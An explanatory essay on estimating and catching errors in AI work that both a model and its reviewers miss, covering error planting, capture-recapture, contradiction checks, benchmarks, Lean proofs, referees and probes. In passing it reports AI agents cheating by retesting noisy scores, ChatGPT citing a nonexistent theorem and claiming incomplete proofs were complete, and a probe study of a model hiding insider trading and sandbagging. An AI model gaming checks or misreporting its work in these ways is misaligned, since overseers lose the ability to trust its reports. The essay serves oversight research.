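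Judging a case before seeing a model's answer takes longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. One group saw the diagnoses of a customised GPT-4 at the start, and the other first wrote down their own. Those who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. Counting only those who followed the instructions, the average for the group that judged first was 723 seconds.

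Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75 percent. The group that judged first scored 82 percent and the other group 85 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the group that judged first scored 8.9 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Limiting a model's influence can also reduce its benefits when the model is usually right.

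People may also be reluctant to change a judgment once they have recorded it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some with planted errors. They often recognised the errors, but revised only 17 percent of their own ratings when the AI was correct and 21 percent when it was wrong. Some of the unrevised ratings may have needed no change.

The order in which the physician and the model answer also affects the model. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, so its list of diagnoses was supposed to be independent. But when the model received the physician's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When the model answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case only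 3 percent of the time. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on only 58 cases, but the difference is large.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same tendency in newer models, though its strength varied widely. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models were given the reasoning of a clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis, they were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy.

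A model that sees a reviewer's notes before writing its checkability report may stop flagging steps that the reviewer has approved. The simplest precaution is to save the model's report and the reviewer's judgment before the model or the reviewer sees what the other wrote.

A report's contents can also affect what reviewers notice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Explanations written by a language model and passages retrieved from the document both saved time, but the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. A report that points reviewers to the relevant lemma or data may therefore be safer than one that gives an argument that the step is sound, although reviewers will take longer to check the evidence.

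### Reviewing a random share of the unflagged parts

When the work is long, reviewers may not have time to judge it before reading the model's report. They can instead read the flagged parts closely, along with a random sample of the rest. Because the sample is random, the model's beliefs about where it went wrong don't affect which unflagged parts they read.

Suppose the 100 errors in the first example are spread over 1,000 steps. The report flags 150 steps, which contain 60 of the errors, and the other 850 steps contain 40. A random fifth of the unflagged steps would be 170 steps with about 8 errors. Lighter review would miss 4.8 of these and close review 0.8, so reviewing the sample closely catches 4 more errors and reduces the total missed from 30 to 26. But it also raises the number of steps that need close review from 150 to 320. Close review of the 150 flagged steps caught 12 more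 errors, which is more than three times as many per hour as close review of the sample.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals routinely review cases that meet certain conditions, such as an unsupported citation or a rare disease, instead of a fixed share of all cases. A model's wrong answers often read like correct ones, they argue, so reviewers should look for particular kinds of failure. Targeted review will probably also find more errors per hour than a random sample, but only if someone has thought of the right conditions. Amoei and colleagues would also use samples of cases from practice to recalculate how often clinicians and the model fail together, which could reveal problems that the conditions miss.

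A random sample is therefore more useful for finding out what a report omits than for removing the errors. If close review of 170 unflagged steps finds 7 errors, the developer has evidence that the other 680 contain many more, and can extend the review or stop relying on the report. Planting a few errors among the sampled steps would also show whether the reviewers were still paying attention.

Reviewers may read the sampled steps less carefully if they know that the model did not flag them. A developer can prevent this by mixing flagged and sampled steps in one list without saying which are which. The reviewers then can't see the model's reasons for its flags, at least until they record a first verdict. Errors are also rarer in the mixed list, 68 in 320 steps instead of 60 in 150, and people who expect fewer errors may look less hard for them.

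The sample can reveal only errors that a closer reading would catch. If the 40 unflagged errors all came from a misconception that the reviewers share, the reviewers would approve all 170 sampled steps. After paying for the additional review, the developer would have more confidence in the report.

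## How to estimate the number of errors nobody has seen

When reviewers read a random sample closely and find nothing, the work may be sound, or it may contain errors they cannot recognise. A developer therefore needs more than a count of reported errors to estimate how many remain. The developer can plant known errors, compare two reviewers' lists of errors, look for contradictions, or compare reviewers' scores with an outside reference.

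### Planting known errors

The developer inserts *K* errors into the work without telling the reviewers where they are, and counts the number *k* that the reviewers find. The share *k*/*K* measures checkability directly. If the reviewers also find *n* real errors, and they catch real and planted errors at the same rate, the estimated number of real errors is

*n* / (*k*/*K*) = *nK*/*k*.

Suppose the developer plants 20 errors, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. They caught 75 percent of the planted errors, so the estimate is 40 real errors, of which 10 are still unseen. Because 20 is a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent, which would put the total number of real errors between 33 and 59.

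Planting errors also shows how many of them get past both the reviewers and the model's report, a number the joint-miss formula requires. But the model did not write the planted errors, and Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. The model may therefore flag a larger share of the planted errors in its report than of its own errors.

In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in software, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers in the example catch only 30 percent of real errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 100, so 70 remain undetected instead of 10.

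In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to plant errors that are harder to find. They took papers accepted at a machine-learning conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 list each paper's main claims, then alter the text so that one claim no longer held. The same model discarded errors it judged too easy. A fresh copy of the model then searched each altered paper, and the researchers discarded any planted error it found. This screening left 39 percent of Gemini's errors and 7 percent of GPT-5's. The final set contains 713 altered papers with one planted error each. The researchers checked 118 planted errors by hand and judged 110 to be genuine.

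Five models, all now old, each listed up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT-5 did best. Its list included the planted error in 39.1 percent of papers and ranked it first in 9.0 percent. These figures do not show what share of real errors a model would find, because the screening had removed the errors that were easy for models. Estimating the number of unseen errors from the detection rate on such a set would probably give too high a number, just as using the rate on easy errors gives too low a number. The results also depended on which model planted the errors. GPT-5 found 44.0 percent of the errors Gemini planted and 30.9 percent of its own.

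*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) combines planted errors with mistakes that models made unprompted. Its five datasets contain about 2,400 usable items on medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. They also record the error in most of the flawed solutions. The table shows how often the best model tested identified the recorded error.

| Flawed work | Error identified |
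|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions with flaws that models wrote on request | 87% |
| Medical answers with models' own mistakes | 80% |
| Science solutions with flaws that experts wrote | 69% |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% |

If a checker finds 40 errors, a catch rate of 87 percent implies about 46 in total, and a rate of 40 percent implies about 100. To choose the right rate, a developer would have to know the mix of real errors in the work, including the unseen ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws is partly artificial and that the mix in their datasets may differ from the mix in practice. The medical answers are somewhat less artificial, but an unprompted mistake could enter that dataset only if an expert recognised it.

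Planted errors have a similar limit, because whoever plants one has to think of it first. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* used errors from a fixed list of types, such as changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place. Xi and colleagues used no list, but the model planting the errors still had to explain what was wrong with each change. A mathematician who wrongly believes that a two-dimensional result also holds in three dimensions would never plant that claim as an error, and might even plant the correct statement as one. Reviewers could therefore find every planted error and still miss every error this misconception causes.

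### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of the number of unseen errors without anyone planting errors first. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) credits Petersen with devising it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer also finds half of all errors, the 30 on the second list imply a total of 60. The two lists contain 50 different errors, so 10 are unseen. In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors with *m* in common, the estimated total is

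*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If there are also 30 errors that both reviewers miss because they share a misconception, their lists and the estimate stay the same. But the true total is now 90, and 40 errors are unseen, four times the estimate. Yet the correlation between the two reviewers' misses over all 90 errors is only about 0.32, close to the figure for people and models in the studies of legal images and medical diagnoses.

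The estimate also depends on how the reviewers work and how their lists are matched. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors find more errors in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise. If two reviewers describe the same error differently and it is counted as two, the match is lost. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem with genetic samples, where a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody recaptures and makes the estimate too high. Each row below starts from lists of 40 and 30 errors.

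| Situation | Errors in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work independently | 20 | 60 |
| Reviewers compare notes | 28 | 43 |
| Reviewers specialise | 10 | 120 |
| Five shared errors go unmatched | 15 | 80 |

A developer could use a model's report as one of the two lists, counting only the flags that turn out to be real errors. The overseer would have to finish reviewing before reading the report, or the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

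Researchers at Bell Labs first applied the method to software inspections in the early 1990s. They did not know the true number of errors in the documents, so they asked the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible. This is weak support, because inspectors have no sense of how many errors they cannot see.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors. Software professionals at NASA had read the documents separately, and the researchers combined their lists to form imaginary teams. The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, the best version's estimate was typically 27 percent below the number of known errors, and the researchers considered no version accurate enough for teams of fewer than four. With four or more, the best versions were those that allowed for some errors being harder to find than others.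 The documents may also have contained more errors than were known, because the known errors in the NASA documents were those that people had discovered later in development.

When some errors are harder to find than others, the estimated total can be far too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors reading documents with 30 errors. In one set-up, each inspector has a 72 percent chance of finding each of 10 easy errors and an 8 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each inspector finds 8.8 errors, with 5.3 in common, and these averages give an estimated total of about 15. Together the inspectors find about 12 errors, so they would conclude that 2 or 3 remain, when the true number is about 18.

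A poor estimate can still lead to a good decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an organisation that repeats any inspection that seems to have found less than 57 percent of the errors. If inspectors find 20 of 30 errors and the estimated total is 24, the estimate is a fifth too low. The organisation still correctly accepts the inspection, because both the estimated share found (83 percent) and the actual share (67 percent) are above 57 percent. In the simulations, a version of the formula that corrects for small samples led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection.

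Other researchers have tried to correct the bias. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (Chun, 2006) uses the correlations among inspectors instead of assuming independence, and reports better estimates in a numerical analysis. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) improves the estimates with a factor based on experience. Both corrections rely on errors that somebody eventually found, so neither can account for a kind of error that everyone has always missed.

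A related method, the Good-Turing estimator, estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. If a developer runs 200 tests on a model and 6 kinds of failure each occur exactly once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) introduces a version for developers who decide as they go whether to keep testing or release the model. The calculation leaves out failures that testers mistake for successes.

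### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions can prove that two models share an error even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one in each pair was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the fraction of false claims that both models accept.

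The floor misses errors that are consistent. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a claim and its opposite, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 percent. In the other 4, both accept only the false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Two models that were right would also accept only one claim, so nobody can tell a shared flip from a shared correct answer without knowing which claim is true.

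The verdicts do not give a useful upper bound either. If the models accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, they could share anywhere from 6 to 90 errors. Collecting more pairs would not narrow this range without some assumption about which claims are true.

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a claim was true and derived its verdict from the probability it gave to answering "Yes". They also trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on labelled claims and compared the probes' verdicts with the models' answers.

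The models' own answers were biased towards "Yes", so the models often contradicted themselves, and the floor captured 71 to 98 percent of their shared errors. For a fairer comparison, the researchers then adjusted the threshold so that the models accepted claims as often as the probes did. The table shows the percentage of shared errors that the floor captured after this adjustment, along with results for one of the two types of probe.

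| Claims | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 78% | 77% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 45% | 34% |
| Answers to questions about a passage | 33% | 5% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 30% | 21% |

The probes had trained on both claims of each pair, which taught them to be consistent. Shared flips made up 73 percent of their shared errors on the questions about a passage. When the probes trained on only one claim from each pair, the floor captured 20 percent of the shared errors instead of 5 percent. Contradiction checks are therefore least informative for checkers that have learned to be consistent, even though consistency is usually desirable.

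Reading internal activity reduced shared errors. With the same adjustment, both models in a pair accepted 13.3 percent of false claims when answering, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1 percent. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy. In the joint-miss formula, the product of the two error rates fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. The correlation itself was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes.

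This breakdown also explains why choosing models from different families helped so little. Doing so lowered the error correlation, but correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the models' families.

To look for errors that the floor misses, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. In the lowest-scoring tenth, 23 percent of the claims were false, compared with 10 percent of all the claims in the ranking. A reviewer who started with that tenth would find more than twice as many shared errors as one who checked the same number of claims at random. But a false claim that both probes accepted with high confidence would be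 near the bottom of the reviewer's list.

The guarantee holds only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. If a badly worded opposite makes both claims true, two models can correctly accept both, and the floor will include an error that does not exist. The experiment involved only models, so it does not show how many errors a model shares with its human overseers.

### Reference answers that share the judges' bias

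A reference answer can expose a consistent error, unless the person who wrote it made the same error. Afrin and Shihab's proposed correction requires reference answers, or anchors, whose errors are independent of the judges' errors. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) tries to estimate how much of the judges' error an anchor shares.

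In Sunkavalli's model, each judge's score is *t* + *c* plus individual noise, where *t* is the true quality of the work and *c* is an error common to all the judges. An anchor's score is *t* + λ*c* plus its own noise, where λ is how much of the judges' common error the anchor shares (0 is none, 1 is all). Let *T* and *C* be the variances of *t* and *c* across many pieces of work. Scores from at least two judges and two anchors give four covariances, shown here with invented values.

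| Scores compared | Covariance in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (*K*) | *T* + *C* | 20 |
| Judges and anchor 1 (*M*₁) | *T* + λ₁*C* | 12 |
| Judges and anchor 2 (*M*₂) | *T* + λ₂*C* | 15 |
| The two anchors (*P*) | *T* + λ₁λ₂*C* | 11 |

There are four equations and four unknowns, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂).

In the example, *T* is (220 − 180)/(31 − 27), or 10, so *C* is also 10, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.5. Half of the covariance between the judges' scores therefore comes from their shared error. Someone who assumed that anchor 1 was free of this error would get 12 for *T* and 0.375 for λ₂, which would make anchor 2 look better than it is.

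The formula fails when an anchor shares the judges' error completely (λ₁ = 1), because *M*₁ then equals *K* and *M*₂ equals *P*, which gives zero divided by zero. A misconception that affects every judge and every anchor equally is more dangerous, because the formula still gives an answer. If the misconception adds 5 to all four covariances, *T* comes out as 15, while λ₁ and λ₂ stay at 0.2 and 0.5. The misconception is then counted as part of the work's quality, and the scores can't be used to detect the mistake.

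The model also assumes that no judge responds more strongly than another to quality or to the shared error, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. Every pair of judges should then have the same covariance, apart from chance variation. Sunkavalli checked this on two real panels, and both failed. For three people who had rated 431 stories, the spread of the covariances was 0.589. If the assumptions held, it would exceed 0.247 only 5 percent of the time. For six language models from different providers, which had scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, the spread was 0.175, above a limit of 0.064.

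Sunkavalli then applied the estimator to the language models anyway, using three artificial anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so the uncorrelated anchor appeared strongly correlated, and the third estimate exceeded 1, the highest possible correlation. After an adjustment based on the answer key, the estimates were 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, which are at least in the right order. But anyone with an answer key could measure the judges' errors directly, without the estimator.

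The estimator works in simulations that satisfy its assumptions, but Sunkavalli acknowledges that nobody has yet validly applied it to a real panel. Reviewers' usual rating scales are also an obstacle. If all the judges and anchors give ratings such as 1 to 5, the scores cannot determine how contaminated an anchor is, however many anchors there are.

### When two methods give the same answer

Of these methods, only contradiction checks can prove that shared errors exist without an answer key, and they give a lower bound on their number. The others estimate the total by assuming some kind of independence. Planting works only if reviewers are as likely to catch a real error as a planted one, capture-recapture only if reviewers miss errors independently, and the anchor method only if the judges share just the one error in the model.

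Agreement between two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose planted errors and capture-recapture both give an estimate of 10 unseen errors in a proof. If the reviewers share a misconception with the person who planted the errors, the proof could contain 30 more errors that they all miss because of it, and neither estimate would change. The estimate of 10 would be reasonable only for the kinds of error that someone involved can recognise.

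## Which checks do not depend on the judgment that the model and its reviewers share

If reviewers share a misconception with a model, reviewing more of its work will not reveal the errors that misconception causes. To find them, a developer needs a check whose result depends on whether the model's claim is true and can contradict what both the model and its reviewers believe.

A check can find many errors without finding any that both the report and the overseer miss. Suppose they both miss 23 of 100 errors, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. A second AI reviewer that finds 70 errors adds nothing if all 70 are among the 77 that the report or the overseer would have caught. An experiment that can expose only 10 errors is more useful if 5 of them are among the 23 that both miss.

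Every check still involves some judgment, because somebody decides what to measure, which statement to prove or which expert to ask. A shared misconception can affect that decision too.

### Experiments, running code and later outcomes

If a program relies on a false theorem, running it on a counterexample will produce a wrong output, even if everyone who read the code approved it. Later events can also expose an error that every reviewer missed. The cancers that two Australian radiologists had both missed were eventually found, but only after the delay that screening is meant to prevent.

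*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes an experiment that judged AI agents' research by benchmark results rather than reviewers' opinions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training the model with it. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the method was credited with the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

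According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These results could contradict experienced people as well as the agents. Thirty runs that started from an expert's idea reached about the same scores as 30 that did not, and the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers addressed. The second comparison is less fair, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

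People still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured the right thing. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. If 5 percent of a benchmark's items rewarded the wrong behaviour, 25 random examples would include none of them 28 percent of the time. Inspectors would also approve a faulty item if they shared the mistaken idea of good behaviour behind it.

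The hidden benchmarks give only partial protection against such a mistake. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a collection that the agents were already optimising for, so a poor definition of power seeking would have affected both sets of games. Chen and colleagues also ran open-ended audits, in which one AI model invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge scores the response. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, and it may share some misconceptions with the Claude model that devised the training methods.

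A check must also be sensitive enough to show when the model and its reviewers are wrong. Anthropic's summary reports that the methods did not degrade the models' general capabilities. A method failed only if a capability score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, because the tests were too small to detect smaller drops. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. These results rule out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues say, but they are poor evidence that the methods did not reduce capabilities at all.

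Noisy scores create a different problem, because an agent can retest the same model in the hope of a luckier result. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of retesting.

The approach does not cover failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to the hard-to-judge research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

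### What a proof checker guarantees

People and models can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. If the kernel works correctly and the proof adds no assumptions, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whatever anyone believes about it.

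A proof checked in Lean can therefore contradict eminent mathematicians. Paul Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even though each finite part is very close to needing only two. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra disproved this in Lean. If the finite parts are close enough to needing only two colours, three are enough for the whole graph.

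Formalisation has also exposed what look like real cases of a model and its reviewers missing the same error. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes having Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition of some classic papers. He read it without noticing that one claim was false, then gave it to a company called Logos to formalise in Lean. Logos replied with an explicit counterexample to the claim. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), formalisation revealed gaps in two cases of a proof that several independent AI reviews had passed.

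The guarantee covers only the formal proof, not the prose version beside it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof draft by ChatGPT that relied on the false assumption that a function never gave the same output twice. Aristotle, an AI tool, detected the error while formalising the proof and substituted a function that worked. The mathematicians discovered the flaw only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out why it had passed.

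### The right proof of the wrong theorem

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, found a mistranslation that reversed the answer to a question for which Erdős had offered $1,000.

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. In a perfect difference set modulo *v*, the differences give every nonzero remainder on division by *v* exactly once. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7 because its differences give each remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is part of a finite perfect difference set. Alexeev and Mixon disproved this by showing that the Sidon set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is not part of any finite perfect difference set.

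A public library of formal statements, run by Google DeepMind, already contained a version of the conjecture, but that version accidentally allowed *v* to be 0. Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary integer arithmetic, so the perfect difference set could be infinite, and every finite Sidon set is contained in an infinite perfect difference set. The formal statement was therefore true and fairly easy to prove, although the conjecture is false. Lean would have accepted a proof, and anyone who trusted the theorem's name would have concluded that Erdős was right.

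Alexeev and Mixon noticed the error by reading the statement. They required *v* to be nonzero and tested their definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the proof, which is more than 6,000 lines long, and nobody needed to check those lines by eye. The definitions and the conjecture took up about a page.

Marshall Hall published a counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed the question, but other mathematicians overlooked it and the problem stayed on lists of open problems. Alexeev and Mixon wanted a formal proof because they could not tell whether Hall's argument contained a flaw that specialists knew about. A formal proof in Lean confirmed that his counterexample was correct.

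Some mistranslations can be noticed because the proof keeps failing. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. A statement that is accidentally too easy produces no such sign, because the proof succeeds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks in one research project because of a shortcut in a definition. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, but the list does not show this kind of shortcut, which changes what the theorem means rather than how the proof works.

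A tool called Comparator prevents a model from substituting an easier statement for the one the examiner supplied. It accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the supplied statement, but it does not detect mistakes in that statement. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from the library where Alexeev and Mixon had found the error. They generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one.

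The kernel can be wrong too, though this is a much smaller worry for honest work. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even with Comparator in use. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug. But The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel in the case of another kernel bug. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate programmers wrote programs that failed on the same input.

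### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

Many claims have no formal version or decisive experiment, but a developer can ask experts who took no part in the work to check them. The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, was larger than most such reviews. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results. Two or three referees graded each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name so that they did not know which system had produced it. The table counts the final decisions in *First Proof Second Batch*.

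| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

A technical fault left ProofCouncil with only nine entries, and faults also disrupted the Momus run. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. A solution with an error could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

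In at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, the model stated that its solution was incomplete, so an overseer could have learned this from the model. In others, the model claimed success. In its answer to problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper does not contain the theorem, which was essentially the result ChatGPT had to prove. On problem 3, two systems relied on lemmas that were missing from the sources they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas.

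The error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 was harder to see. The proof cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero), and that gap was the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers thought a non-specialist would have had trouble isolating the mistake. The solutions generally treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so how thorough a solution looked was a poor guide to where its errors were.

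Fresh experts can contradict a model and its usual reviewers, but only about things the experts know or can work out. The people who set the problems also suggested the referees, so the two groups may have learned from the same books and may share a false belief common in their field. Referees can partly protect against this by refusing to accept an unproved claim merely because they believe it. On problem 8, one solution cited a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, but still treated the missing proof as a major gap.

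This kind of review takes a lot of work. Thirty people spent two days on it, or about one and a half person-days per solution. That was still quick for mathematics, where reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

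### Reading what a model represents

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers do not. A developer can train a probe on this activity, using claims easy enough to label reliably, and then apply it to harder claims that reviewers have already labelled. If the model represents truth the same way for easy and hard claims, the probe's output can differ from a label that the reviewers got wrong.

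Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character called Alice, and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained on the Alice prompts were often right about the Bob prompts too, even when the models answered wrongly. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between the two settings, or 75 percent when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. If the models' answers scored 0.20 with Bob and 0.90 with Alice, a probe that recovered 89 percent of the gap would score about 0.82 with Bob.

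The experiment shows that a probe can find the right answer when a model gives a false one, but its design ensured that the models encoded the right answers, which they needed for Alice. Later work on deception has the same feature. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, studied a Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests. Their probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of at least 0.96, although they did not consider it a robust defence. When Gorbett and colleagues tested probes on ordinary true and false claims, with no deception involved, pairs of models still shared many errors.

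A probe's output is calculated entirely from the model's internal activity, so a probe cannot detect a distinction that the model does not represent. Suppose a model has learned from human writing the false belief that a two-dimensional result also holds in three dimensions, and nothing in its activity distinguishes this belief from its true ones. Any probe that accepts the true beliefs will then accept the false one too. A larger probe or more training labels would not change this.

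A probe trained on reviewers' verdicts about hard claims may learn to predict the verdicts rather than whether the claims are true, like the human simulator in the diamond example. Training the probe only on easy claims reduces this risk, but someone has to decide which claims are easy, and a claim based on a shared misconception can seem very easy to judge.

When the model does represent the truth, even an imperfect probe can narrow the search for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers have mislabelled 10 of 1,000 claims, and a probe is 95 percent accurate both on those 10 and on the rest. It will disagree with the reviewers on about 59 claims, of which 9 or 10 are their mistakes. Checking a disputed claim would then reveal a reviewer's mistake about one time in six, compared with one in a hundred for a claim picked at random. The probe cannot show which of the disputed claims the reviewers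 got wrong, so all 59 need to be checked by a proof, an experiment or an outside expert.

### Reach, delay and cost

| Check | Errors it can reach | Errors it can miss | Delay and cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment or benchmark | False predictions about a measured result | A measure that does not match the goal | About 30 minutes of training per method in Chen and colleagues' experiment | Claims with a measurable result |
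| Later outcome | False predictions about real use | Harms that nobody records or traces to their cause | Often months or years | Events that people can observe |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps and hidden assumptions | A formal statement with the wrong meaning | Hours to days for recent AI formalisations | Claims with a precise formal version |
| Fresh expert review | Mistakes that outsiders can recognise | Misconceptions common to the field | About 1.5 working days per First Proof solution | Any subject with willing experts |
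| Probe | Errors that the model's activity contradicts | Anything the model does not represent | Very quick once trained | Models whose activity is accessible |

Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee, and AI has made it much faster to produce. When Buzzard declined to read a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question of Grothendieck's, its sender had Fable formalise it, which took about four hours. Buzzard then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was the right one and the proof compiled. In August, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic. Claude agents wrote and checked the intermediate statements. A mistake in one of those could waste time but not make the final theorem false, because the proof checker's kernel checks how every part is used.

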